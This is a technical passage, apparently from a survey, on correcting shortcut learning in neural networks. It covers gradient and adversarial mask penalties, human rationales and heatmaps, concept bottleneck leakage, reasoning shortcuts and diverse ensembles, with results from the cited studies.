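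Ross and colleagues used log probabilities because they worked best in practice. A likely reason is that the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when a model is confident, whatever features the model relies on. With two classes and a probability p for one of them, the derivative of the summed logs is the derivative of the model's raw score multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is close to 1 or −1 when the model is confident.

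The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant regions, where they should be zero, and does not constrain those in relevant regions. Enlarging the relevant gradients instead would require a target size, and nobody knows what it should be. It should often be small, because changing a few pixels of a cow's leg should not stop a model from recognizing an obvious cow. However, a model can satisfy the penalty by using some other feature that nobody has marked.

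If someone marks every input, the penalty becomes a general defence against adversarial examples. Ross (2018) reports in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this defence matched or beat adversarial training against the attacks of the time.

### Choosing the weight

Developers normally choose a weight like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. On Decoy MNIST images where the shade of a grey square reveals the digit, a network that relies on the squares is right nearly every time, so this method would lead developers to set λ₁ to zero.

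Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. In their tests, accuracy on pictures without the shortcut peaked there, and missing the balance by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger λ₁ made the first term negligible, and the model did no better than guessing. Developers who have masks could also scramble the masked regions of their validation pictures, which would break the shortcut.

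### Experiments with known shortcuts

When Ross and colleagues masked the squares in Decoy MNIST, test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the network's score on plain digits.

A second test, Iris-Cancer, joined the records of 100 breast tumours to measurements of 100 iris flowers, so that each diagnosis always came with the same species. A network trained on all 34 features averaged 92% accuracy, which fell to 81% when it was tested without the four flower measurements. When those four were masked in training, test accuracy was almost the same with or without them. Ross and colleagues had built both shortcuts, so they knew exactly which features to mask.

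In the tiny coloured pictures where ordinary training always learns the corner rule, penalising input gradients at the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, 5% of the training set, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated ones. Over a wide range of weaker penalties and fewer annotated pictures, the network learned a mixture of the two rules.

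Masks also reduced the number of labeled examples needed, as the theory of restricted classes predicts. When everything except the corners was masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while ordinary training needed almost 10,000. Masking the corners lowered accuracy when there were few examples, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

### Why a flat gradient is not enough

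The central weakness of the method is that a gradient describes only what happens very close to a training example. Suppose an input x measures the background, from 0 for sand to 1 for grass, and a model's output is a steep S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(x − 0.5)))

Its derivative is 40·f·(1 − f), which is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at both x = 0 and x = 1. If every training picture shows either pure sand or pure grass, the gradient is practically zero on all of them. Yet the output goes from almost 0 on sand to almost 1 on grass. The curve is steep only around x = 0.5, where there are no training pictures.

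The loss of Ross and colleagues would heavily penalise this particular model, because it penalises the gradient of the summed log probabilities, which is 40 at x = 0 and −40 at x = 1. But the penalty almost disappears if the same curve is in a hidden layer. If the raw score is 10·f(x) − 5, the probability of "cow" is 0.7% on sand and 99.3% on grass, but the penalised gradient is only about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Even with λ₁ = 1,000, the penalty on each picture is less than a billionth.

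Heo, Piratla and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023). They fitted a small network to points in a plane and penalised its gradient in the vertical direction, so that only horizontal position should matter. The boundary between the classes ran vertically past every training point but curved in between. It straightened only when they also heavily penalised the size of the parameters, the third term of the loss. They show that the output of a network with one hidden layer can still change in proportion to the distance moved and the size of the weights. Small weights keep a function that is flat at the training points from rising steeply elsewhere, but they also weaken the model's response to features it should use.

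Decoy MNIST may be unusually favourable to the method. It pairs its ten digits with ten evenly spaced shades of grey, so training penalises the gradient at ten points along the range of shades. With pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, training would penalise it only at the two ends of the range from grass to sand.

### Measuring contributions instead of slopes

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's score into two parts, layer by layer. One part, β, comes from a chosen group of inputs, and the other contains everything else. The penalty is the distance between β and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant group. Because β measures what the group adds to the score, the penalty can catch a steep step between training examples. The method can also penalise combinations of inputs,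 and it avoids taking the gradient of a gradient, which would more than double memory use.

Rieger and colleagues tested the new method on photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones did, so an ordinary network learned to treat patches as a sign that a lesion was benign. On test pictures without patches, the ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.56. Penalising the patches' contribution to the prediction raised the score to 0.61, while penalising their gradient lowered it to 0.46. The gradient penalty was at a disadvantage because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and could not search more widely for good settings. Leaving the pictures with patches out of the training data gave 0.59, almost as good as the new method.

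*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) proposes another alternative, based on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one of its training examples changed. The penalty multiplies a simplified influence score for each input value by that value's input gradient, then squares the result. This was meant to give a more precise picture of the decision boundary and correct the model in fewer passes through the data. On Decoy MNIST it did need fewer passes, but the whole run took nine minutes instead of seven. The method does not fix the locality problem, because the penalty is still zero wherever the input gradient is zero.

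Shao and colleagues compared the two penalties on photographs of horses and dogs, some of which carried a source tag that an ordinary network used as a clue. They scrambled either the tag region or everything else.

| Training | Tag region scrambled | Everything else scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 74% |
| Gradient penalty | 81% | 65% |
| Influence penalty | 84% | 76% |

They consider the influence penalty better than the gradient penalty because it gave the highest accuracy without the tag. But a network that ignored the tag should score about 50% when only the tag is intact, and the network trained with the influence penalty scored 76%, slightly more than the ordinary network. By that measure, the gradient penalty removed more of the shortcut. On photographs of plant leaves, where the background was the shortcut, the influence penalty did better on both tests. Accuracy rose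 from 50% to 62% with the background scrambled and fell from 70% to 51% with the leaf scrambled.

### Changing the whole masked region

Heo and colleagues address locality directly by combining masks with adversarial training. They add to the ordinary loss a second loss, measured after the worst change to the masked inputs:

max_{‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ} L( f(x + ε ⊙ m), y )

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, so the attacker can change only the inputs marked as irrelevant. The limit κ can therefore be far larger than in ordinary adversarial training without damaging the object. In the sand-and-grass example, an attacker with κ = 1 can move a cow from grass to sand, where the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.7%. The loss there is about 5, while the gradient penalty was less than one billionth.

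The same difference appears in the example with shape, background and texture. A gradient penalty on background and texture at the two training pictures is not guaranteed to rule out any of the 64 rules, because a network can implement any of them while its output stays flat near those pictures. If an attacker can instead set background and texture to any value during training, each training picture fixes the answer for all four inputs with its shape, and only the shape rule remains.

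Heo and colleagues search for the worst change in two ways. The first takes repeated gradient steps, as in ordinary adversarial training, and can miss the worst change. The second, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values for each masked pixel through the network. The resulting range of scores is guaranteed to contain every score the allowed changes could produce. Training then uses the lowest score in the range for the correct class and the highest for each of the others. In large networks, the range becomes too wide to be useful.

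Both methods work less well when many inputs are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has one slightly noisy core feature and D irrelevant copies of the label, trained with random changes to the copies instead of the worst change. If the core feature's noise has variance 1/K, the model gives that feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 100, the weight is 0.91 for ten irrelevant copies but only 0.2 for 400, because random changes to many copies average out. Finding the worst change also gets harder as the number of masked inputs grows.

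Their comparison used the leaf and skin-lesion photographs and a harder Decoy MNIST, in which a decoy fills half of each picture and randomly swaps sides with the digit. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
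| Worst change, by search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst change, by guaranteed bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combinations did best on all three datasets, with a large gain on Decoy MNIST, which the gradients may explain. With the gradient penalty alone, the decoy's typical gradient was tiny but still about a quarter of the digit's, which had also shrunk. With guaranteed bounds alone, the decoy's gradient was only a twentieth of the digit's but remained large in absolute terms. Combining the two methods made the decoy's gradient small both in absolute terms and relative to the digit's.

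Some of these figures should be treated with caution. The skin-lesion results varied by several points between runs, about as much as many of the differences between methods. Heo and colleagues chose their Decoy MNIST settings using validation images whose decoys no longer matched the digits, and making such images requires knowing the shortcut. Contextual decomposition may have performed poorly because Heo and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, whereas Rieger and colleagues had used a large pretrained one for skin lesions.

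Even networks trained with the methods that did well still relied somewhat on the shortcut. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches beside benign lesions, accuracy on those pictures fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained by search, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with both bounds and a gradient penalty. Training with the combined methods also takes 3.5 to 7 times as long as training an ordinary network, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty alone.

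### Small datasets and large models

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) asked whether the gradient penalty helps when a model has few examples and no obvious shortcut to avoid. They trained small networks to distinguish simple drawings, such as triangles pointing up from triangles pointing down, then tested the networks on new shapes that followed the same rule. With balanced classes, the penalty beat ordinary training in three of seven comparisons.

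The penalty did not reliably shrink the version space either. Ordinary networks trained on the same 100 drawings of foxes and cats agreed on 59% of test pictures, while networks trained with the penalty agreed on 47%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Tao and Shokri suggest that the two parts of the loss often pull the parameters in opposite directions and cancel out. Their own method alternates between training on the labels and making the network's features for the whole picture resemble its features for the marked region alone. It performed best in all seven comparisons, and networks trained with it agreed on 92% of the fox and cat pictures.

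Training large models from the start with a gradient penalty takes too much compute, so researchers add the constraint to pretrained models in a short second round of training. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) did this in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* with several vision transformers and a modern convolutional network. They consider input gradients too unstable in transformers, so they use relevance maps, which trace a prediction back through the layers and score each patch of the picture between 0 and 1. The bounded scale provides the target that Ross and colleagues lacked, so the loss raises relevance inside the marked regions as well as lowering it outside.

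With 1,500 training pictures, the method made three transformers more accurate on five collections of unusual pictures, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles, and largely preserved their accuracy on ordinary ones. Training on the maps alone made the maps closely match the marked regions but severely reduced accuracy, so Elisha and colleagues also trained the models to keep their own predictions.

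### What the penalties cost in accuracy

With a correct mask, the gradient penalty can leave accuracy nearly unchanged, as on the original Decoy MNIST, but it has lowered accuracy substantially on photographs. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on six animal classes from Salient ImageNet, which marks core and spurious regions, and then added noise to the spurious regions.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Noise in spurious regions |
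|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| Worst change, by search | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% |

The gradient penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by eight points and still left the network less accurate under noise than one with no penalty. Adding the search for the worst change reduced the drop on ordinary pictures to under two points and raised accuracy under noise by six points.

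An average can also hide worse results for some patients. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but the share of cancers the network recognised fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, though this share varied widely between runs. A hospital would still want to know about the drop before accepting the penalty as an improvement, even with a correct mask.

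A wrong mask can do harm without lowering accuracy. If the corner rule had been the intended one in the coloured pictures of Ross and colleagues, masking the corners would have made the network learn the top-row rule instead, and testing on pictures of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. If a mask blocks every rule that works, accuracy drops to chance, so the mistake is easy to notice.

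Masks can also be incomplete. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) includes masks that cover only half of each grey square in Decoy MNIST. The uncovered half has the same shade, so a model can still use it to identify every digit without being penalized.

People may even endorse a mask that works against their aims. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. An ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network, as many people would want, changed these figures to 44% and 23%. Training the network to give race more importance lowered them to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. Race probably helped the network interpret other features, such as age, that are distributed differently in the two groups.

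A pixel mask cannot separate core from spurious features when both occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues coloured each handwritten digit according to its class, then inverted the colours in the test. Because the colour is in the strokes, a mask that covers it also covers the shape. An ordinary network and one trained with a gradient penalty both scored 0.2%. Colour can be identified from a single pixel, but shape only from a group of pixels, so they used contextual decomposition to penalise the contributions of single pixels. This raised accuracy to 31.0%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the 96% or more that networks reach on plain digits.

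## Human annotation of regions, words and concepts

Ross and colleagues used masks to mark the pixels a model should ignore. People can also mark what a model should use: the words that make a review favourable, the part of a scan that shows a tumour, or a named concept such as "has a red beak". A name can separate features that a mask cannot, such as a digit's colour and shape. These annotations help only if the trained model uses what people marked, which is harder to establish than early work assumed.

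### What people supply and what it costs

Researchers have used marked words, or rationales, to train text classifiers since work by Zaidan and colleagues in 2007. Annotators already read each text to label it, so they can highlight the decisive words in the same pass. One large collection, e-SNLI, has about 549,000 training pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. HateXplain has about 15,000 social-media posts with hateful or offensive wording marked.

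Most text collections have no human-marked words, and Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, describe such marks as costly to obtain. They tried an automatic substitute based mainly on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the words that people marked in e-SNLI. Training on these automatic marks brought a model's explanations closer to the human ones in two of three collections.

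Human marks also depend on the instructions given to annotators. Training on them lowered classification performance only in e-SNLI, where the instructions led annotators to skip words that the two sentences share. Annotators also disagree, and keeping only the words they all marked may not be best. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained models on HateXplain and found that using every word marked by any annotator mostly helped more than using only the words marked by all of them.

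Marking image regions takes more work, because someone has to outline them, and in medicine that person is a specialist. Eye tracking can instead record where people look. Concept labels take even more work. Labelling 5,000 pictures for 100 concepts would require half a million yes-or-no judgements. Models trained on pictures and captions can supply these labels automatically, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get even some basic visual concepts wrong.

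Methods that train on marked words and regions usually add a second term to the loss, as with the gradient penalty. This term measures the distance between the human marks and an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributes to the output. For text, the attribution is usually attention, the weights a transformer network uses to combine information from different words. These weights add up to one, so if an annotator marks 4 words in a 20-word sentence, the target is 0.25 for each marked word and zero for the other 16.

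### Models that match the marks without using the words

A model can reduce the second term by starting to rely on the marked words, or by changing the attribution without changing which words it relies on. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) distinguished the two by checking the trained models with attribution methods not used in training.

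Researchers trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases to mark where the model should direct its attention. In one version, the loss compared these marks with attention in the model's last layer. In another, it compared them with attention combined across all layers, and training had to bring the distance between the two close to the lowest achievable value, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

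The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 50. DecompX is an attribution method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network, and it was not used to train any of the models. The last two columns give F1 scores out of 100, first on new sentences from the same collection and then averaged over four other collections of reviews. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

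| Training | Last-layer attention | All-layer attention | DecompX | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Marks on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Marks enforced on all-layer attention | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

In the second row, the attribution used in training changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed. This can easily happen in a transformer because, by the last layer, the position of the word "marvellous" also holds information from the rest of the sentence. A model can therefore attend to that position and still base its answer on other words.

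The third row shows that training can make a model rely on the marked words, since all the attributions moved together. But accuracy fell by about three points on the same collection and two on the others. Human annotators leave some useful words unmarked, and a model trained to follow their marks loses the benefit of those words.

Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the small gain on other collections in the second row came from fewer bad runs. On one collection of film reviews, the spread between runs fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. They also found no relation between how well a model's attributions matched the marks and how well it did on new collections, which counts against the usual explanation that the model now relies on better words. They studied only one model and one task, though, and other tasks may have marks that cover more of the useful words.

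Kamp and colleagues tested more tasks, building 14 classification tasks from six collections. They trained four small language models on each task, three times with marks on last-layer attention and three times without. The marks improved the average score in 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. These 27 improvements, out of 56 combinations of model and task, are about what one would expect if the marks made no difference. Only ten of the improvements were consistent across runs, and five of those were with BERT.

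BERT's one large gain came in deciding whether a sentence contains an argument, on topics absent from training. The marks raised its F1 score by 14% on these topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other three models did not improve on the new topics. Since all of these models trained on last-layer attention, the results are limited evidence of what happens when a model actually relies on the marked words.

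Sufficiency is a common test for judging in advance which marks are worth training on. It measures how much a model's confidence in the correct answer drops when the model sees only the marked words. If confidence stays at 0.9, the score is zero and the marks are sufficient. Kamp and colleagues expected sufficient marks to help most, but found no significant relation between sufficiency and benefit across collections. On individual texts, they more often found the opposite of what they expected, as models tended to do better on texts where the marked words alone were not sufficient. This is partly arithmetic, because confidence in the correct answer can fall a long way only if it starts high.

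### Heatmaps and what they leave out

For images, the usual attribution is a heatmap. A class activation map, for example, is a weighted sum of the network's final features at each location, using the weights for one class. Summing the map over all locations gives that class's score, apart from a constant, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

Any loss that uses only the correct class's map has a loophole. If a network adds the same amount to both classes' maps along the edge of the picture, the edge lights up in the heatmap, but the difference between the two scores, which determines the answer, stays the same.

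Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, trained networks on false human maps that marked only the edges of each picture. Most of the resulting heatmaps highlighted the edges. Subtracting the heatmap for the wrong class from the heatmap for the right one usually made the chest or face reappear. Earlier research had shown that this kind of training, called passive fooling, need not lower accuracy.

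They then tried to close the loophole with three new losses that use real human marks to constrain the maps for both classes. The baseline network was also trained on human marks, but with only the correct class's map constrained, so the results do not show whether training with marks is better than training without them. Each network's score was the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, averaged over ten runs.

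The three losses, which are harder to satisfy by accident, helped on one of the three tasks. On chest X-rays, all three did slightly worse than the baseline, scoring 0.855 to 0.857 against 0.866. In detecting fake irises, they scored between 0.752 and 0.790 against a baseline of 0.786, but individual runs varied by about 0.09. In detecting computer-generated faces, one loss raised the score from 0.602 to 0.609 and the other two raised it to 0.651, which is still not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

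The same loophole matters for how researchers judge success. Many report a measure of localisation, the share of the heatmap that falls inside the region people marked. Faithfulness is separate: it is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model relies on. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, with three types of tumour.

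The study's training method rewards a network for producing consistent heatmaps, so that flipping a scan also flips its heatmap. Experienced radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the study used their outlines only to score the results, not for training. It therefore cannot show whether a network follows human marks, but it does test the measure that researchers use to decide this.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistent heatmaps |
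|---|---|---|
| Share of heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |

The first two rows measure localisation, and both improved. The next three test faithfulness by changing the scan and measuring the network's confidence. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred scan and restores the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, so confidence should recover quickly if the heatmap is faithful. Deletion removes those pixels first, so confidence should collapse. Region removal does the same with whole patches. One of these three measures improved, one got worse and one did not change.

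These tests are imperfect too, because a scan with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in training. The study also used only one collection and one random seed, and the changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The rise from 11.2% to 18.0% is therefore not good evidence on its own that reliance on the tumour increased, though the results don't establish that it stayed the same either.

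There was reason to suspect a shortcut because earlier research had found that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from other information, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. On pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was 94.9% accurate, but only 3.2% of its heatmap was inside the tumour. A known shortcut can be tested more directly by removing it from the picture, as Heo and colleagues did with the coloured patches beside skin lesions.

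### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, build the human features into the structure of the model instead of adding a penalty. The model has two stages:

c = g(x), ŷ = f(c)

The first stage, g, turns an input x into scores for a list of named concepts, such as "red beak" and "webbed feet". The second stage, f, which is often a weighted sum, computes the answer ŷ from those scores alone. Training uses concept labels for the first stage and labels for the correct answer for the second. If the model mistakes an orange beak for a red one, a person can correct that score and f will recompute the answer.

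The restriction limits how accurate the model can be. Suppose two species are equally common, and 90% of the first and 20% of the second have a red beak. If the model's only input is whether the beak is red, its best strategy is to predict the first species for red beaks and the second for all others, which is right 85% of the time. An unrestricted network might tell the species apart every time by the shape of the wing. If someone thought to add "long wings" to the vocabulary, the restricted model would recover some of that accuracy.

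How much accuracy is lost depends on how strictly the model enforces the bottleneck. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested five designs that train on concept labels. They report that hard bottlenecks, which round every concept to yes or no, often perform worse at the task and are difficult to train. Some other designs add a bypass that also gives the second stage unrestricted information about the picture. This recovers accuracy, but the model's predictions are no longer guaranteed to depend only on the concepts. Closing the bypass can reduce accuracy substantially, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

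### Concept scores that carry extra information

Even without a bypass, a bottleneck can pass on more information than its concepts are meant to carry. In the bird example, suppose the first stage gives red-beaked birds a score of 0.99 if they belong to the first species and 0.95 if they belong to the second. For birds without a red beak, the scores are 0.05 and 0.01. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. But a second stage flexible enough to distinguish the four values can identify the species every time, so accuracy rises from 85% to 100%, even though knowing only whether a bird has a red beak should not allow this.

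Researchers call this leakage. The measure that Alshami and colleagues use for each concept is

max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) )

Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the label. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. With two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether the beak is red removes 0.40 bits of that uncertainty, while knowing the leaking score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.60.

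*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports lower measured leakage, averaging 0.052 per concept for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Two designs that represent each concept in a richer form leaked about twice as much, with averages of 0.098 for concept embedding models and 0.108 for probabilistic ones. These figures come from a single training run with concepts that an algorithm discovered, so small differences mean little. Even a small average leakage per concept can add up over dozens of concepts.

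A fourth design, called ECBM, had a leakage score of only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts, so nothing needs to leak. The low score is therefore not a good reason to choose it.

With enough concepts, a model can be accurate even when the concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a weighted sum of an image's internal features can separate the classes, a weighted sum can usually still separate them after the features pass through a bottleneck of random concepts, provided there are roughly as many concepts as features. This is because 512 independent weighted sums of 512 numbers are enough to work out all the original numbers. High accuracy from a large vocabulary is therefore no evidence that the concepts' meanings contribute to the predictions.

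*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which a model is retrained after the concept labels are shuffled among the pictures. The shuffled labels reveal nothing about a picture or its class, so if the model still classifies pictures well, the information must have leaked. A second test replaces the model's concept scores with the true values and checks whether accuracy drops. In these tests, a bottleneck that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, because its second stage predicted the class from the exact scores.

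Rounding removes the information in the decimals, and Alshami and colleagues confirm that hard bottlenecks leak less than soft ones. But rounding does not stop leakage through mistakes. If the first stage predicts a red beak for every bird of the first species and for none of the second, it labels 85% of beaks correctly, and its predictions reveal the species perfectly. This helps explain why Alshami and colleagues also found that training for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage.

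A model can predict a concept accurately without using the part of the picture that shows it. If birds with red beaks usually sit on water, a network can learn to predict red beaks from the water, and the concept labels will not reveal this. Alshami and colleagues compared the heatmap for each concept with the part of the picture that shows it and found a consistently weak match, although heatmaps are an imperfect guide, as the brain scans showed.

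### Right answers from wrong concepts

The problem is worse if people supply the rule that connects concepts to answers but don't label the concepts themselves. The model can then give correct answers using concepts that don't mean what people intended, as when a car confuses pedestrians with red lights but still correctly stops. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

In an example from their introduction, a network sees two handwritten digits and must output the sum. It reads each digit separately, then a fixed rule adds the two readings. Every training example shows either a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, or a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5.

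The network can read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6, since these also add up to 9. It can also read the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Every training answer is still correct. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit needed to make 9, which gives ten possibilities. The 3 and the 2 can be read in six ways, so there are 60 ways to read the four digits, of which one is intended. Various kinds of extra help reduce this number.

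| Extra help | Ways to read the digits |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must have different readings | 36 |
| The network must also say whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for the 5 | 6 |
| The network must also give the product | 4 |
| Labels for the 5 and the 3 | 1 |
| Both the comparison and the product | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 | 1 |

The second row is for reconstruction, a method that requires the network to redraw the picture from its concepts. A network that reads both the 4 and the 2 as a 4 cannot redraw both correctly, because it has the same concept for each. Reconstruction cannot detect when a network swaps the labels of digits, so more than half of the readings remain possible.

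Even with the product added, the network can still read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, and it can swap the 2 and the 3 in the same way, because a product, like a sum, stays the same when the two numbers change places. Marconato and colleagues overlook this when they state that adding the product leaves only the intended reading. The comparison rules out these swaps, though on its own it leaves 15 readings.

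The result in the last row depends on the network classifying each digit separately. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the value of the 5, which fixes the 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the 3 and the 2. A network that takes both digits as input at once can assign the 5 a different value in each pair. It has 10 ways to label the first pair, 6 for the second and 9 for each of the two new pairs, or 4,860 combinations. For such a network, more varied training data increase the number of solutions.

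If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, and all of them occur in training, a network that reads the whole input at once can substitute any of them for any other, which multiplies the number of solutions by M^M. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone multiplies the number of solutions by ten billion.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy for shortcuts, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. An alternative that needs fewer labels is to give the network a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and make it classify new inputs by their similarity to these. This can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if each concept forms its own cluster in the network's internal features, but that condition is hard to meet for street scenes.

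The remedies for shortcuts have so far worked best on simple pictures. Marconato and colleagues list results for four of them: concept labels, prototypes, automatically inferred concept labels, and a penalty that spreads predictions over more concepts. Concept labels and prototypes removed every shortcut in tasks with digits and geometric shapes, but none of the four removed every shortcut on real driving footage.

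Teaching the model several tasks at once, as in the table, requires extra labels for each task. Nobody has a general method for choosing tasks that remove the remaining shortcuts. Even correct concepts are not enough if the model also has to learn the rule, as Bortolotti and colleagues showed in their experiment with odd and even sums.

### What annotation excludes

Annotation can exclude only the features that people thought to rule out, and only to the extent that it constrains the model. In the example with shape, background and a faint texture, suppose the texture is on the animal's coat and someone outlines the animal in every training picture. If the model uses only what is inside the outline, 4 of the 64 rules remain: shape, texture, and their AND and OR combinations. The rules that use texture remain because the texture is inside the outline and nobody can see it to exclude it. If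 the model merely produces a heatmap that fits the outline, all 64 rules remain.

A bottleneck with the single concept "cow-shaped" can still rely on grass, although it seems stricter because its answer is designed to depend on shape. Its shape detector has to be learned from training pictures in which every cow-shaped animal stands on grass and has the texture. The concept labels are therefore identical to the labels "cow" and "camel", and the same 64 rules fit them. A detector labeled "cow-shaped" can respond to grass and still make no errors on these pictures.

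To rule out the grass detector, people have to label shape in pictures where the animal's shape doesn't match its usual background. Labeling the shape in two such pictures, a cow on sand and a camel on grass, both without the texture, would reduce the 64 rules to 16, but ordinary labels for the same pictures would do the same.

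## Ensembles that keep several hypotheses for a later choice

Masks, marked words and concept labels all require people to specify in advance what a model should use. A developer who can't do this can train several models that fit the same data in different ways and choose between them later. Choosing can require as little as one label, but getting the models to rely on different features is harder.

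### Why ordinary ensembles agree

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Developers normally average the models' predictions. Different starting weights have little effect on which features the models use. For example, every network that Ross and colleagues trained on the tiny coloured pictures learned the corner rule.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, found the same thing with pictures that show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. They then paired digits and vehicles at random and tested whether ordinary networks could identify the vehicles. Accuracy was 50.0% in every run, so the networks had learned only the digits. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves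 for one simple setting that the standard training algorithm favours the shortcut.

Independently trained models don't always rely on the easiest feature. In a toy problem with three useful inputs, Lee and colleagues found that the models all used a roughly equal mix of the three. But the developer still gets several copies of one rule, so labels can't help much in choosing between them. On the bird benchmark where the background always matches the bird in training, using labelled target pictures to pick the better of two ordinary networks raised worst-group accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.0%.

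### Finding another explanation

An early remedy from Ross and colleagues, called find-another-explanation, applies their gradient penalty without human masks:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, mark the input values with the largest gradients, typically those at least two thirds as large as the maximum.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on its gradients at the marked values.
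4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the marks, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

On the coloured pictures, the first model used the corner rule, the second used the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the accuracy the network reached on plain digits, although nobody had marked the grey squares. On Iris-Cancer, the initial model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models were less accurate in training but more accurate on test records without those measurements.

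The method needs no target data, but later models can return to a rule that was already rejected. In the last rounds on Decoy MNIST, some models began using the squares again. The marks accumulate, so they probably came to cover the digits as well as the squares, and the penalty no longer favoured either. As with any gradient penalty, a model can also keep using the old rule while its gradients on the marked features stay small.

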